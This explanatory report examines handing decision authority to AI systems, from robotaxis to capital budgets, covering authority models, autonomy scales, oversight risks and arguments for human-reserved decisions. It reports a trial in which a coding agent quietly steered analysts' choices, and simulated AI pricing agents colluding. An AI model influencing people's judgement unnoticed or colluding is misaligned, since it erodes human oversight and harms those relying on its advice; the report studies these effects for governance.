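# Giving AI Systems Authority over Strategy and High-Stakes Decisions: Risks, Oversight and Accountability

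## What is handed over when an AI system decides

Organisations have used computers to prepare decisions for decades, and more recently they have begun to let artificial intelligence (AI) systems make some of those decisions. A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, decides when to change lanes, and a purchasing system agrees a price with a supplier, without a person approving either choice before it takes effect. Decision authority is the power to make a decision that is acted on without anyone else's approval. Delegation means passing that power to another person or to an AI system, and economists call the person or organisation on whose behalf the delegate decides the principal. Many of the systems that now receive such authority are AI agents, which take actions with tools, money or machines rather than only producing text.

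This report covers decisions ranging from driving to strategic planning. Driving errors usually become apparent within seconds, and anyone can count them. Strategic planning means choosing an organisation's goals and dividing its resources among them over months or years, and a bad plan may take as long to become apparent. Both can involve high-stakes decisions, where errors cause severe harm or are hard to reverse.

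### Four roles in one budget

An AI system can inform a decision, recommend one, decide within limits, or set the goals. It can play any of these roles in preparing a capital budget, a company's plan for dividing its investment money among projects. For example, a manufacturer might have €100 million to invest and forty proposals from its plants.

If the system only informs, it forecasts demand and estimates what each proposal would cost and return. The finance committee then debates the figures and picks the projects. If the system recommends, it gives the committee a list of twelve projects, with reasons, and the committee can accept, amend or reject the list.

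When the system decides within limits, the committee no longer votes. The board fixes the total budget, caps any single project at €10 million and rules out plant closures. Within those limits, the system commits the money, places the orders and moves funds away from projects that are running late. A system that sets the goals also sets those limits. It decides whether the company should seek growth abroad or better margins at home, how much it should invest, and what return counts as success.

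Few organisations will fit one role neatly. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) point out that authority attaches to particular actions, such as proposing, approving, executing, stopping or reassigning work, and that a participant may hold only some of these powers. They write about laboratories, where one party may choose a hypothesis, another authorise the experiment and a third stop it. Authority over money can be divided in the same way, so the manufacturer's system might halt a late project on its own but need the committee's consent to start a new one.

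### Formal and real authority

Requiring a person's signature is a poor test of who decides, because the person who signs may not control the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes this problem in human organisations. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over what is decided. Shareholders have formal authority over a board but limited control of it. Top executives may dominate the board, and they often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

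In their model, a principal and a subordinate look for one project to carry out among several that seem identical at first. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise that probability by working harder. The principal earns a profit of B from her own favourite project but only αB on average from the subordinate's, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests agree. At least one project is so bad that neither would choose without knowing what the projects are worth.

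Suppose the principal keeps the formal right to decide. When she knows the payoffs, she picks her own favourite. When she does not and the subordinate does, she signs the proposal in front of her, because αB is better than nothing and better than a guess. Her expected payoff, before the cost of her own effort, is

EB + (1 − E)eαB

and the subordinate holds real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

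Suppose, as an invented example, that the subordinate is an AI system that knows the payoffs of capital budget proposals nine times in ten (e = 0.9), and that the finance director studies the proposals closely enough to know them six times in ten (E = 0.6). The system then has real authority over 36% of decisions. If proposals pile up until she knows the payoffs only one time in ten, the system's share rises to 81%, though she still signs off on every project. How much the company loses depends on α. If the system's choices serve the company almost as well as her own (α = 0.9), the expected payoff falls from 0.92B to 0.83B. If α is 0.5, it falls from 0.78B to 0.51B.

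Aghion and Tirole derive several conditions under which real authority shifts to subordinates while formal authority stays with their superior. For example, the superior may have too many subordinates to supervise, or a decision may be too urgent to investigate. An AI planning system can create both conditions because it can produce proposals faster than a committee can read them.

They also give two reasons for a principal to hand over the formal right to decide. A subordinate whom nobody can overrule works harder to find good projects, and one who values the freedom will accept lower pay. Neither reason applies easily to software, but the principal's shortage of time and information still does, and in the model that shortage shifts real authority to the subordinate without anyone changing the rules.

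*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to a human agent who works beside an AI system, with the principal choosing which of the two makes the final decision. In this model, the human puts in less effort as the system improves, whichever of them decides, and less when the system decides than when the human does. A company can therefore do better with a less reliable system than it could have built, if a more reliable one would stop its staff from investigating for themselves.

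Their basic model assumes that an AI system which knows the payoffs will pick what the principal wants. They relax this by adding bias, but the principal can choose that bias. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) starts from the opposite situation, where a company buys its system from a vendor and cannot see or renegotiate the values the vendor trained into it. Park argues that when such a system supplies both the options and the framing of the trade-offs, it can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. In the manufacturer's case, twenty-eight of the forty proposals never reach the committee, so a member who would have preferred one of them has no way of knowing.

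Park calls the result "stacked delegation", because the company delegates judgement to a system whose vendor has already set the boundaries of that judgement. To measure those boundaries, Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after alignment training, which fits a model to values the vendor has chosen, such as honesty and harm avoidance. Across 20 scenarios with two options each, the trained version was much less able to switch its recommendation when the context gave a legitimate reason to switch. In separate ranking tasks, the training also changed which stakeholders the model put first. Two-option scenarios are much simpler than a capital budget, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The direction of the effect still matters, because some of the real authority that a manager loses may go to the vendor rather than to anything inside the company.

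A person who approves an AI system's recommendation can still have real authority over the decision. Zheng and colleagues argue that this person must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or pass it upwards. For the capital budget, the evidence would have to include the proposals that the system rejected. Aghion and Tirole note that companies have traditionally kept long-term investment decisions at headquarters and left purchasing and short-term investment to their divisions. If a headquarters committee approves a slate of proposals it cannot examine, its control over long-term investment is only formal.

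### Authority, autonomy and the loop

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026) distinguishes a system's authority, which is the set of decisions it may make, from its autonomy, which is how independently it makes them. People often blur the two by calling any system with a lot of power "autonomous". A system that may approve only repairs under €10,000, but does so all night without supervision, has narrow authority and high autonomy. One that may divide the whole €100 million budget, but consults the finance director at every step, has wide authority and low autonomy.

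Autonomy is also separate from ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, since a developer can use the same model and tools to build an agent that asks before each action or one that never asks. More autonomy does not reliably improve results. Trumpler and colleagues scored the autonomy of agents in the beer distribution game, a standard supply chain simulation, and found only a weak link with costs. Higher autonomy helped the firms furthest from the customer and hurt those closest.

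Two arrangements for human control recur throughout the debate. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Advance approval suits a capital budget, because an investment can usually wait a week for a vote. Steering decisions cannot wait for approval, so the person behind the wheel of a self-steering car can only be on the loop.

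Aghion and Tirole described an arrangement very close to the second one and called it contingent delegation. The agent starts work without prior approval, and the principal may review it later and stop it. Stopping the work causes losses of its own, so she overrules the agent only when she would lose more by letting it continue. She therefore lets smaller errors stand even after she has noticed them. A supervisor on the loop who faces the same tradeoff will do the same.

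### Scales for cars and for agents

Engineers have long graded how work is divided between people and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. The best-known scale today is in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard. It sorts driving features into six levels according to who steers and controls speed, who watches the road and responds to it, who takes over when something fails, and whether the feature works everywhere or only under stated conditions.

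| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Taking over after a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who stands ready | Limited |
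| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The big step is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the driver supervises constantly and so is on the loop. At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must take the wheel when the system prompts them, which neither phrase about the loop describes well. From Level 4 up, everyone in the car is a passenger. People may still help remotely. For example, if unexpected roadworks block a Level 4 car, a remote assistant can send it a new path, which the car then drives itself.

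The levels describe roles, and SAE International states explicitly that a role is what someone is expected to do under the car's design. A driver who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver. A level therefore describes something like formal authority, not how safely the car drives or whether the human is doing their assigned job.

AI agents have no equally settled standard. Feng and colleagues' scale has five levels, each named after the user's role, and they illustrate it with one request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At Level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for search terms or summaries. At Level 2 the user is a collaborator, who edits the agent's plan, divides up the tasks and can take over any of them. At Level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks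 for preferences and expertise, and the user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take over directly. At Level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches an action that requires sign-off. At Level 5 the user is an observer, who can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch.

Level 4 puts a human in the loop for some actions and leaves the rest unchecked. Level 5 puts a human on the loop only in a weak sense, since the observer can end the work but cannot correct it. The two levels may also be closer than their numbering implies. Feng and colleagues note that if a Level 4 agent needs only a quick click before it can earn money, its risks are much like those of a Level 5 agent that needs no click.

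The same label can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents an older scale by Morris and colleagues, which names its levels after the AI system's role, alongside a newer one by Feng and colleagues. "Consultant" on the older scale means an AI system that contributes only when a person calls on it, while on the newer scale it means a person whom a largely independent agent consults.

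Neither the driving scale nor Feng and colleagues' agent scale has a level for setting goals. A note in the driving standard excludes the "strategic aspects" of driving, such as choosing the destination and when to travel, so even a Level 5 car goes where someone sends it. Trumpler and colleagues, who drew on several agent scales, likewise leave ownership of the goal with a human at every level, although at Levels 4 and 5 the agent takes over interpreting it. Leaving out goal-setting matters little for a car, because a street address needs hardly any interpretation. In strategy, however, a board might instruct a system to "secure the company's long-term position". The board still owns that goal, but the goal is so loose that the system does much of the goal-setting by interpreting it.

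### Delegation in late 2026, and five views of it

Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that robotaxi fleets were growing on three continents by December 2026 and that a fully driverless service had just opened on the Las Vegas Strip. Companies use AI in recruitment, resource allocation and strategic planning, according to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026). At Walmart, AI agents already conduct many supplier negotiations. In September 2025, Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement. In research, including research on AI itself, some agents carry a project from the first idea through the experiments to a draft paper, and in some systems a person decides at set checkpoints whether the work continues.

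Opinion on what oversight and accountability these handovers require falls into five broad views.

- Some decisions must stay with people however well AI systems perform, a position that a 1979 IBM training manual, which Bonderud, in *AI decision-making*, quotes, took for all management decisions on the ground that nobody can hold a computer accountable.
- AI systems may decide, provided that a person approves their decisions or watches them with the power to step in.
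- Authority should follow a proven record, so that a system gains more of it only as its measured results in that particular task justify the next step.
- The organisation that delegates must answer for the result, whatever mixture of people and software it used to reach the decision.
- The handover as a whole needs limits, because many transfers that look reasonable one at a time could together leave people without effective control, above all if AI agents take over the work of building their successors.

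## How the risks change when the decision moves to an AI system

When an AI system has the authority to decide, a bad decision takes effect directly, without a person first choosing to act on it as they would with a recommendation. The handover also changes how fast decisions are made, how widely one mistake spreads, and whether anyone can still decide differently. The five views differ on how to contain these changes, and none denies that delegation also has benefits.

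### What organisations gain

Park lists four kinds of work in which AI systems relieve the shortage of managers' attention: sorting incoming cases, proposing options, condensing long documents, and answering what-if questions. The committee reviewing the manufacturer's capital budget may read the fortieth proposal less carefully than the first, but an AI system does not tire. It can also compare every proposal with market data that no committee member has time to collect.

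AI assistance has produced modest gains in strategy work. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes a randomised experiment in which 976 managers devised a strategy for a start-up to cut restaurant food waste. On a five-point scale scored by experts, managers who could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, improved their strategies by 0.26 points more than managers who worked alone. A purpose-built system of three AI assistants did not raise the experts' ratings on average, although it did for managers with at least ten years' experience. The system raised managers' estimates of their own chance of success by about three percentage points, so the average user became more confident without having a better strategy.

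An AI system can also make decisions more consistent, since a company can apply the same criteria to every proposal, but this consistency is not automatic. The London School of Innovation (LSI), in *How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (2025), points out that two practically identical cases can receive different outputs because of a model update or a small difference in the data. *Beyond Black Boxes* summarises a 2025 study by Doshi and colleagues, which found that single AI evaluations of strategies were erratic, while the average of many was reliable. A company may therefore need to run the same proposal through a model several times and average the results.

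### Less time to object, and too much to review

When a system only advises, some time passes before anyone acts on its answer. If the manufacturer's system sends its list of projects to the committee on Monday and the orders go out on Friday, anyone who sees the list in between can object. An engineer with no vote might remember that one of the suppliers nearly went bankrupt last year.

Nguyen (2026), in *Who May Command?*, argues that AI agents remove this interval because they can select a target, call a tool and alter a database without stopping. If the system commits the budget itself, the engineer may first hear of the project when the supplier confirms the order. To object, she must then ask the company to cancel a contract, which costs money. A company can deliberately restore the interval, for example by holding large orders for two days. But speed is often why it delegated the decision,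 and rivals that do not wait put pressure on it to drop the delay.

The volume of decisions also makes errors hard to catch. Suppose a purchasing system places 5,000 orders a day and 1% of them, or 50, contain a serious error. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each order can check 48 in an eight-hour day, and on average will come across one bad order every two days. Checking every order would take more than a hundred reviewers, which would probably cost more than the system saves.

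The company can instead send only some orders to a person, such as those above a certain value or where the system reports low confidence. LSI treats the choice of threshold as a governance decision because it determines how much risk the organisation accepts. A confidence threshold lets through every error the system makes with high confidence. The company could also keep having people approve every order and let them hurry. Nguyen writes that "Approval becomes a click", though his essay gives no figures on how often this happens.

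### Gaps in the instructions

No set of instructions covers every case. Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves some contingencies open, and the outcome then depends on who has the right to decide. Park applies this idea to AI systems and notes that prudence, fairness and safety margins are especially hard to measure or write into a contract. A human purchasing manager fills such gaps by drawing on knowledge of the company or calling someone. An AI system fills them with whatever its training and other instructions make most likely, and might do so without asking anyone.

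For example, the manufacturer's board might tell its system to cut supply costs by 10% without closing any plants. The system moves every order to the cheapest supplier, whose only factory is on a flood plain. This breaks no rule, because the board never told the system to keep a second supplier. It hadn't needed to tell its purchasing managers, none of whom would have dropped one. If a flood then stops production, there may be a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for the harm because nobody controlled or foresaw what the system did.

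Writing more instructions helps, but Park's model implies a limit. It treats a vendor's training as leaving the system a budget, κ, for moving away from its default recommendation. The budget is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the system recommends an option with probability p₀ by default, then a company can get it to favour the alternative only if

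κ ≥ −½ ln[4p₀(1 − p₀)]

The formula's threshold is the minimum required to reverse a system's default. It is 0.51 for a system that picks its default 90% of the time, 1.61 at 99%, and 2.76 at 99.9%, so the strongest defaults are the hardest to shift by instruction. The company usually cannot see how large a budget its vendor has left.

### How advice becomes policy

An organisation can also hand over a decision without choosing to. LSI gives the illustrative case of a recruitment team that uses a model to rank candidates "for convenience". The ranking is usually sensible, so checking it starts to feel wasteful, and disagreeing with it takes time and perhaps an explanation. Eventually the shortlists match the model's ranking and hiring managers stop challenging it, although nobody decided that the model should choose. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough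 checking, speeds up this drift.

A randomised trial at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows how far advice can determine a decision within a single piece of work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data from a fictional farm cooperative and recommend whether it should extend or end an advisory service for its farms. Each worked with an AI coding agent and faced four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, where either option was defensible. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent's hidden instructions also required it to stay honest and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

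The analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the analysts kept formal authority over the method while much of the real authority passed to the agent.

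The evidence on the final recommendation is weaker. The agent's leaning on that question shifted the analysts' recommendations by 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, however, the agent's leanings on the four methods and the recommendation together predicted 82% of the analysts' recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The task was also fictional, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Analysts risked little by going along with the agent because neither option was wrong, and they might resist more if the result had consequences for them.

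The agent also improved the work. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. A company that banned the agent to protect its analysts' judgement would probably get worse analyses.

### Losing the skill to take a decision back

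A board can withdraw a system's authority in one meeting, but someone must then be able to make the decisions. After delegation, people see fewer ordinary cases and get less practice. New staff may never learn the work, and those who did it before eventually leave. Unlike a Level 4 self-driving car, which can bring itself to a stop if its system fails, a company cannot suspend its strategy while it trains new planners.

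Managers build practical wisdom through experience, reflection and dealing with people, and they may build less of it if they outsource their thinking to generative AI. A paper described in the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) calls this "epistemic de-skilling". The paper sets out a theory and does not measure how managers' skills change. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn* that the theory also allows for the opposite result. Managers may lose judgement if they use AI as a shortcut under time pressure, but they may gain it if they must explain and defend their decisions.

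Existing skill already affects how well people check an agent's work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more often willing to finish less so they could break the task down and examine the agent's output. The sample was small, and the study did not follow participants over time. But if expertise prompts people to check, a company that lets its expertise fade will find it harder to notice when it should take a decision back from the AI.

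### One mistake in a thousand firms

In the Anthropic trial, coin flips varied the agent's leaning from one analyst to the next. But companies that use the same commercial model may all get a similar leaning. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned this could produce a false consensus. It could also lead many companies to make the same mistake at the same time.

If the managers of a thousand firms each have a 1% chance per year of making a ruinous mistake, independently of one another, then on average ten firms fail each year. In more than 99 years out of 100, the number is between 3 and 19, and the chance that hundreds fail in the same year is practically zero.

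Now suppose that all thousand firms adopt the same AI model. Each year it has only a 0.5% chance of making a ruinous mistake, but if it does, it makes the mistake in every firm. The average falls to five failures a year, but in 99.5% of years no firm fails, and in the rest all thousand fail together. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one such collapse is almost 10%.

Adopting the model has halved each firm's own risk, so each has a good reason to use it. The danger is visible only across all the firms together. If ten firms fail, the other 990 can hire their workers and serve their customers, but if all of them fail, no firm is left to do so.

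Real firms would fall somewhere between these extremes, because they give a model different data and their managers reject some of its advice. For n firms that each fail with probability p, the standard deviation of the yearly number of failures is

√(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

where ρ is the correlation between any two firms' failures. The independent managers give a standard deviation of about 3. The shared model gives about 71 if ρ is 1, and still about 22 if ρ is only 0.1. Even a weak link between the firms can therefore make the worst years much worse while the average improves.

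Shared models can also do harm when there is no disaster. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a group of decision-makers can make worse decisions overall by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what any of them used before. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two firms that hire from the same pool, where half the applicants are highly productive. Each firm has jobs for a quarter of the pool, and its AI system can read either CVs or application letters, which are equally informative. If both systems read CVs, the firms together hire the top half of a single error-prone ranking, and 69% of their recruits are highly productive. If one system reads letters instead, a good applicant with a weak CV can still be hired on the strength of their letter, and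 the figure rises to 73%.

Using models from different vendors may not restore much independence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. Some answers may have leaked into the training data, which would distort those figures. But in simulated markets where AI agents set prices, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found significantly less collusion when every firm used a different model than in the average single-model market.

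### Narrower options

Many firms could also end up with similar strategies because their managers never see the alternatives. The World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026) argues that AI produces a plausible definition of a problem so easily that managers have less incentive to look for another. It also argues that companies using the same models arrive at similar assumptions, even when each has its own data. The article is an argument rather than a study, but several experiments are relevant to its claims.

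Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, tested large language models on seven common business tensions. The models mostly favoured differentiation over commoditisation, augmenting workers over automating their jobs, and the long term over the short term, whatever company the researchers described. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that the tests covered seven models and 15,000 simulations, and that in many cases the preference remained when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons. If every firm in a market is advised to differentiate, some should probably compete on price instead.

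These tests covered only models, and managers might recognise fashionable advice and ignore it. Human consultants follow fashions too, so it is important to compare the models with people. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any claim that models agree too much depends on which models and questions the researcher includes, and on the baseline chosen for how much independent advisers would agree.

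Ballestero and colleagues did compare models with people, though on much simpler tasks, such as naming a city. When pairs were rewarded for giving different answers, two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for two people. In their written reasoning, the models often recognized that they should choose something obscure, but copies of a model tended to choose the same obscure thing. Pairing different models reduced the overlap, as did telling a model to list many answers and pick one at random. A company would probably not want to choose its strategy at random, however.

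Two experiments studied people working with AI on problems closer to strategy. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes a randomised trial with 305 MBA students. AI help increased the number of alternatives they produced. Their alternatives had less strategic focus if the help began while they were still defining the problem, but not if it began only when they were generating and evaluating ideas. The researchers suggest that the early help anchored the students' later search. The trial measured focus within each student's work, so it does not show that different students converged on similar ideas. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, comes closer to testing convergence by comparing a human crowd with individuals working with AI. The individuals often did better on quality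 and strategic viability, while the crowd scored higher on novelty and produced most of the unusual ideas.

Other findings suggest that narrowing is avoidable, or at least smaller than it looks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined code that people submitted to data-science contests between 2019 and mid-2026. The wording of the code became more alike, but the study found no evidence that the approaches did. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that newer models can generate more diverse product ideas, and that pooling ideas from several vendors' models increases diversity further. A company might therefore get a wider list of options by using several vendors' models, even if those models make similar errors when judging the list.

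The design of the tool can also affect how varied people's ideas are. Warwick Business School's *AI bubbles* reports an experiment with 104 people in a laboratory and 245 in an online innovation contest. Participants whose search tool was designed to show varied results produced twice as many distinct clusters of ideas as those with a standard search. The experiment altered a search engine, so the size of the effect may differ with a language model. None of these studies followed competing companies over several years to see whether their strategies grew more alike.

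### Driving and planning compared

The damage these mechanisms do depends on how soon someone notices an error and whether anyone can still correct it. Driving and planning differ greatly in both respects.

| | Driving | Planning over several years |
|---|---|---|
| Time to feedback | Usually seconds | Months or years |
| Number of comparable decisions | A fleet makes millions in similar conditions | A company makes a few major plans per decade, each in different conditions |
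| Reversibility | The system can correct most small errors at once, but a serious crash is permanent | The board can change the plan, but it may not recover the money, staff or time |
| Who bears the harm | Passengers and other road users | Employees, investors, suppliers, customers and local communities |
| Can anyone measure success? | Largely, by counting crashes and injuries | Only partly, because results also depend on luck and on competitors |

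The number of decisions matters because rare errors take many trials to detect. If a system has no failures in n independent trials, a common statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than 1% of the time therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure. A robotaxi fleet can complete 300 trips within hours. A company that adopts one major plan every three years would need 900 years, and its market would change during that time. Some driving risks also take a long time to measure, since fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet must cover a great distance before anyone can estimate their rate.

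A plan's faults can stay hidden because the evidence that would expose them does not exist until the company has spent the money. Suppose that the manufacturer's system commits €60 million to a new plant because it forecasts that demand for electric pumps will double. The company spends the first year obtaining permits and the next two building. During those years, everything the board can measure, such as spending against budget and construction progress, may look excellent. The company cannot properly test the forecast until the fourth year, when the plant opens and it can see whether customers buy the pumps.

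Weak sales would not prove that the AI system's forecast was bad, since a recession or a rival's price cut might also explain them. Nobody can observe how the projects that the system rejected would have turned out. By the time the sales figures come in, the system may have based three more annual budgets on the same forecast.

The board can get some of the feedback earlier by releasing money in stages, for example by paying for a small production line before a whole plant. This helps only if the early stage tests the assumption most likely to be wrong. A small line shows whether the company can make the pumps, but not whether demand will double.

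## The view that some decisions must stay with people

If a company needs four years to find out whether an AI system's plan was any good, it has a practical reason to leave planning to people. Many who want to reserve decisions for people also argue that some decisions would be wrong to hand over even to a system that made them well. A non-delegable decision is one that a law or policy reserves for people.

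### Deciding badly, and deciding at all

People who want to reserve some decisions for humans often argue both that AI systems decide badly and that they should not make these decisions even if they decide well. Better systems could make the first claim false but would not affect the second. When people make both claims at once, it is hard to tell what evidence would change their minds.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue mostly from risk. They sort agents into five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model has no effect on what the program does next, and at the highest, it writes and runs new code. They then assess how rising autonomy affects values such as accuracy, consistency and safety. Some effects are mixed, since a more autonomous agent can help its user more but can also replace employees.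 Other effects get steadily worse. For example, an inaccurate model may only pick the wrong tool at a low level, but can set off a chain of errors at a higher one.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that developers should not build agents that can write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", since such an agent could override human control. It favors semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control. Agents that write and run code are now ordinary products, so the proposal depends heavily on what counts as a constraint and whether the constraints work. If tests showed that unconstrained agents caused less harm than people doing the same work, most of this argument would fail.

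The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made the other kind of argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), holding that people should keep some acts of thought for themselves however intelligent machines become. Pope Leo XIV took a related position on 30 October 2026, when he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, 2026) reports that he also warned against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, because this could obscure human responsibility. Oversight is a weaker demand than Weizenbaum's, because a system that decides while a person watches could still satisfy it.

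The 2017 Asilomar conference on AI produced a milder principle, that humans should choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI systems. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, that it is unclear what would violate this principle, since people build AI systems and so in some sense delegate everything the systems do. He took it to require that people consciously decide which decisions machines make. On that reading, a board could delegate its whole strategy to an AI system if it consciously chose to.

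### Why a good decision might not be enough

The best-known argument of principle is the one about accountability in the 1979 IBM manual. Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, makes a similar point in *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026): "A bot cannot be held personally responsible in law". Nobody can fine, disqualify or imprison a bot in a way that matters to it.

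The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He assumed that killing in war is permissible only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths. Suppose that an autonomous weapon attacks soldiers who are surrendering. Its programmers did not choose the target and may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes. The commander who sent it could not predict what it would do. Punishing the weapon makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because no one can justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause.

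An organisation might close this responsibility gap by agreeing beforehand to answer for whatever its system does. That works fairly well for compensation, since a robotaxi company can pay the victim of a crash without anyone finding a guilty engineer. It works less well for blame, because paying for a wrongful killing does not identify anyone who did wrong.

Accountability also includes explaining a decision to the people it affects and answering their questions. An AI system can write a fluent explanation, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that philosophers usually explain an action by the agent's beliefs, desires and ability to act for reasons, and they doubt that AI agents have agency in this sense. If they are right, the explanation may have little to do with why the system chose as it did. People don't reliably report their own reasons either, as the analysts in the Anthropic trial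 showed, but an employer can question its analysts again later and dismiss them if their answers are poor.

A separate argument is that the people affected by some decisions are owed a human judgement. Suppose the manufacturer is considering closing a plant with 400 workers. A manager can visit the plant, listen to the workers and understand what losing a job would mean to them. She may still close it, and her forecast may be worse than the AI system's. But on this view, the workers have a legitimate complaint if nobody capable of understanding their loss considered it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (2016) gave people a related right to refuse decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly serious effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases authorised by law.

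The argument that some decisions must stay with people is strongest for decisions about particular people, such as prison sentences, dismissals and the choice of whom to kill. It is much weaker for business decisions, such as whether a manufacturer should make electric or hydraulic pumps. Even when an official decides a case, they exercise little judgement if they spend only two minutes on it.

The democratic argument applies to public power. A minister may award a contract with taxpayers' money because voters elected a parliament that can question the minister and bring down the government. Voters have not elected an AI system, but this cannot be the whole objection, because governments also give unelected central bankers and judges a great deal of power. Those officials, however, hold office under a law that sets out how they gain and lose it, and they can go to prison for taking bribes.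 A parliament could pass a similar law for an AI system, though it would still have to name a person to answer parliament's questions.

All these arguments depend on some way of telling which decisions to reserve for people, and severity alone does not work. Braking too late can kill someone, yet few people want a human to approve each use of a driverless car's brakes. Greene gives the example of a walking robot whose controller is happy to let it choose where to put each foot. Conn asks whether readers would also let a car choose their destination. A sensible first rule is that people set the goals and the system chooses the means, but instructions never list every unacceptable means. Greene notes that nobody who tells an employee to solve a problem adds that the employee should not murder anyone.

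### What the law already reserves

Company law contains a simple version of the view. The Delaware General Corporation Law, which governs most of the largest US companies, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires only one director on each board to be a natural person, so the others may be companies. Parliament passed a stricter rule in 2015 requiring all directors to be natural persons, with exceptions, but ten years later ministers had still not brought it into force. An AI system is neither a human being nor a company, so it cannot be a director under either law.

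These legally binding rules limit who may sit on a board, but they don't limit where the board gets its opinions. Human directors in Delaware could adopt an AI system's strategy unchanged every year, and a British corporate director could be a shell company whose owner follows all of an AI model's recommendations. Directors might face liability for deciding so carelessly, but the natural-person rule itself would not stop them.

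Boards are adding their own policies. Birchall reports a survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, in which 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should continue to make. Board Intelligence, which ran the survey, sells AI software to boards. Its chief executive, Pippa Begg, expects AI systems to sit in on meetings and interrupt, but called giving them a formal legal vote "a dangerous leap". A headhunter told Birchall he knew of boards that had given a bot a seat and a vote, although this was very uncommon.

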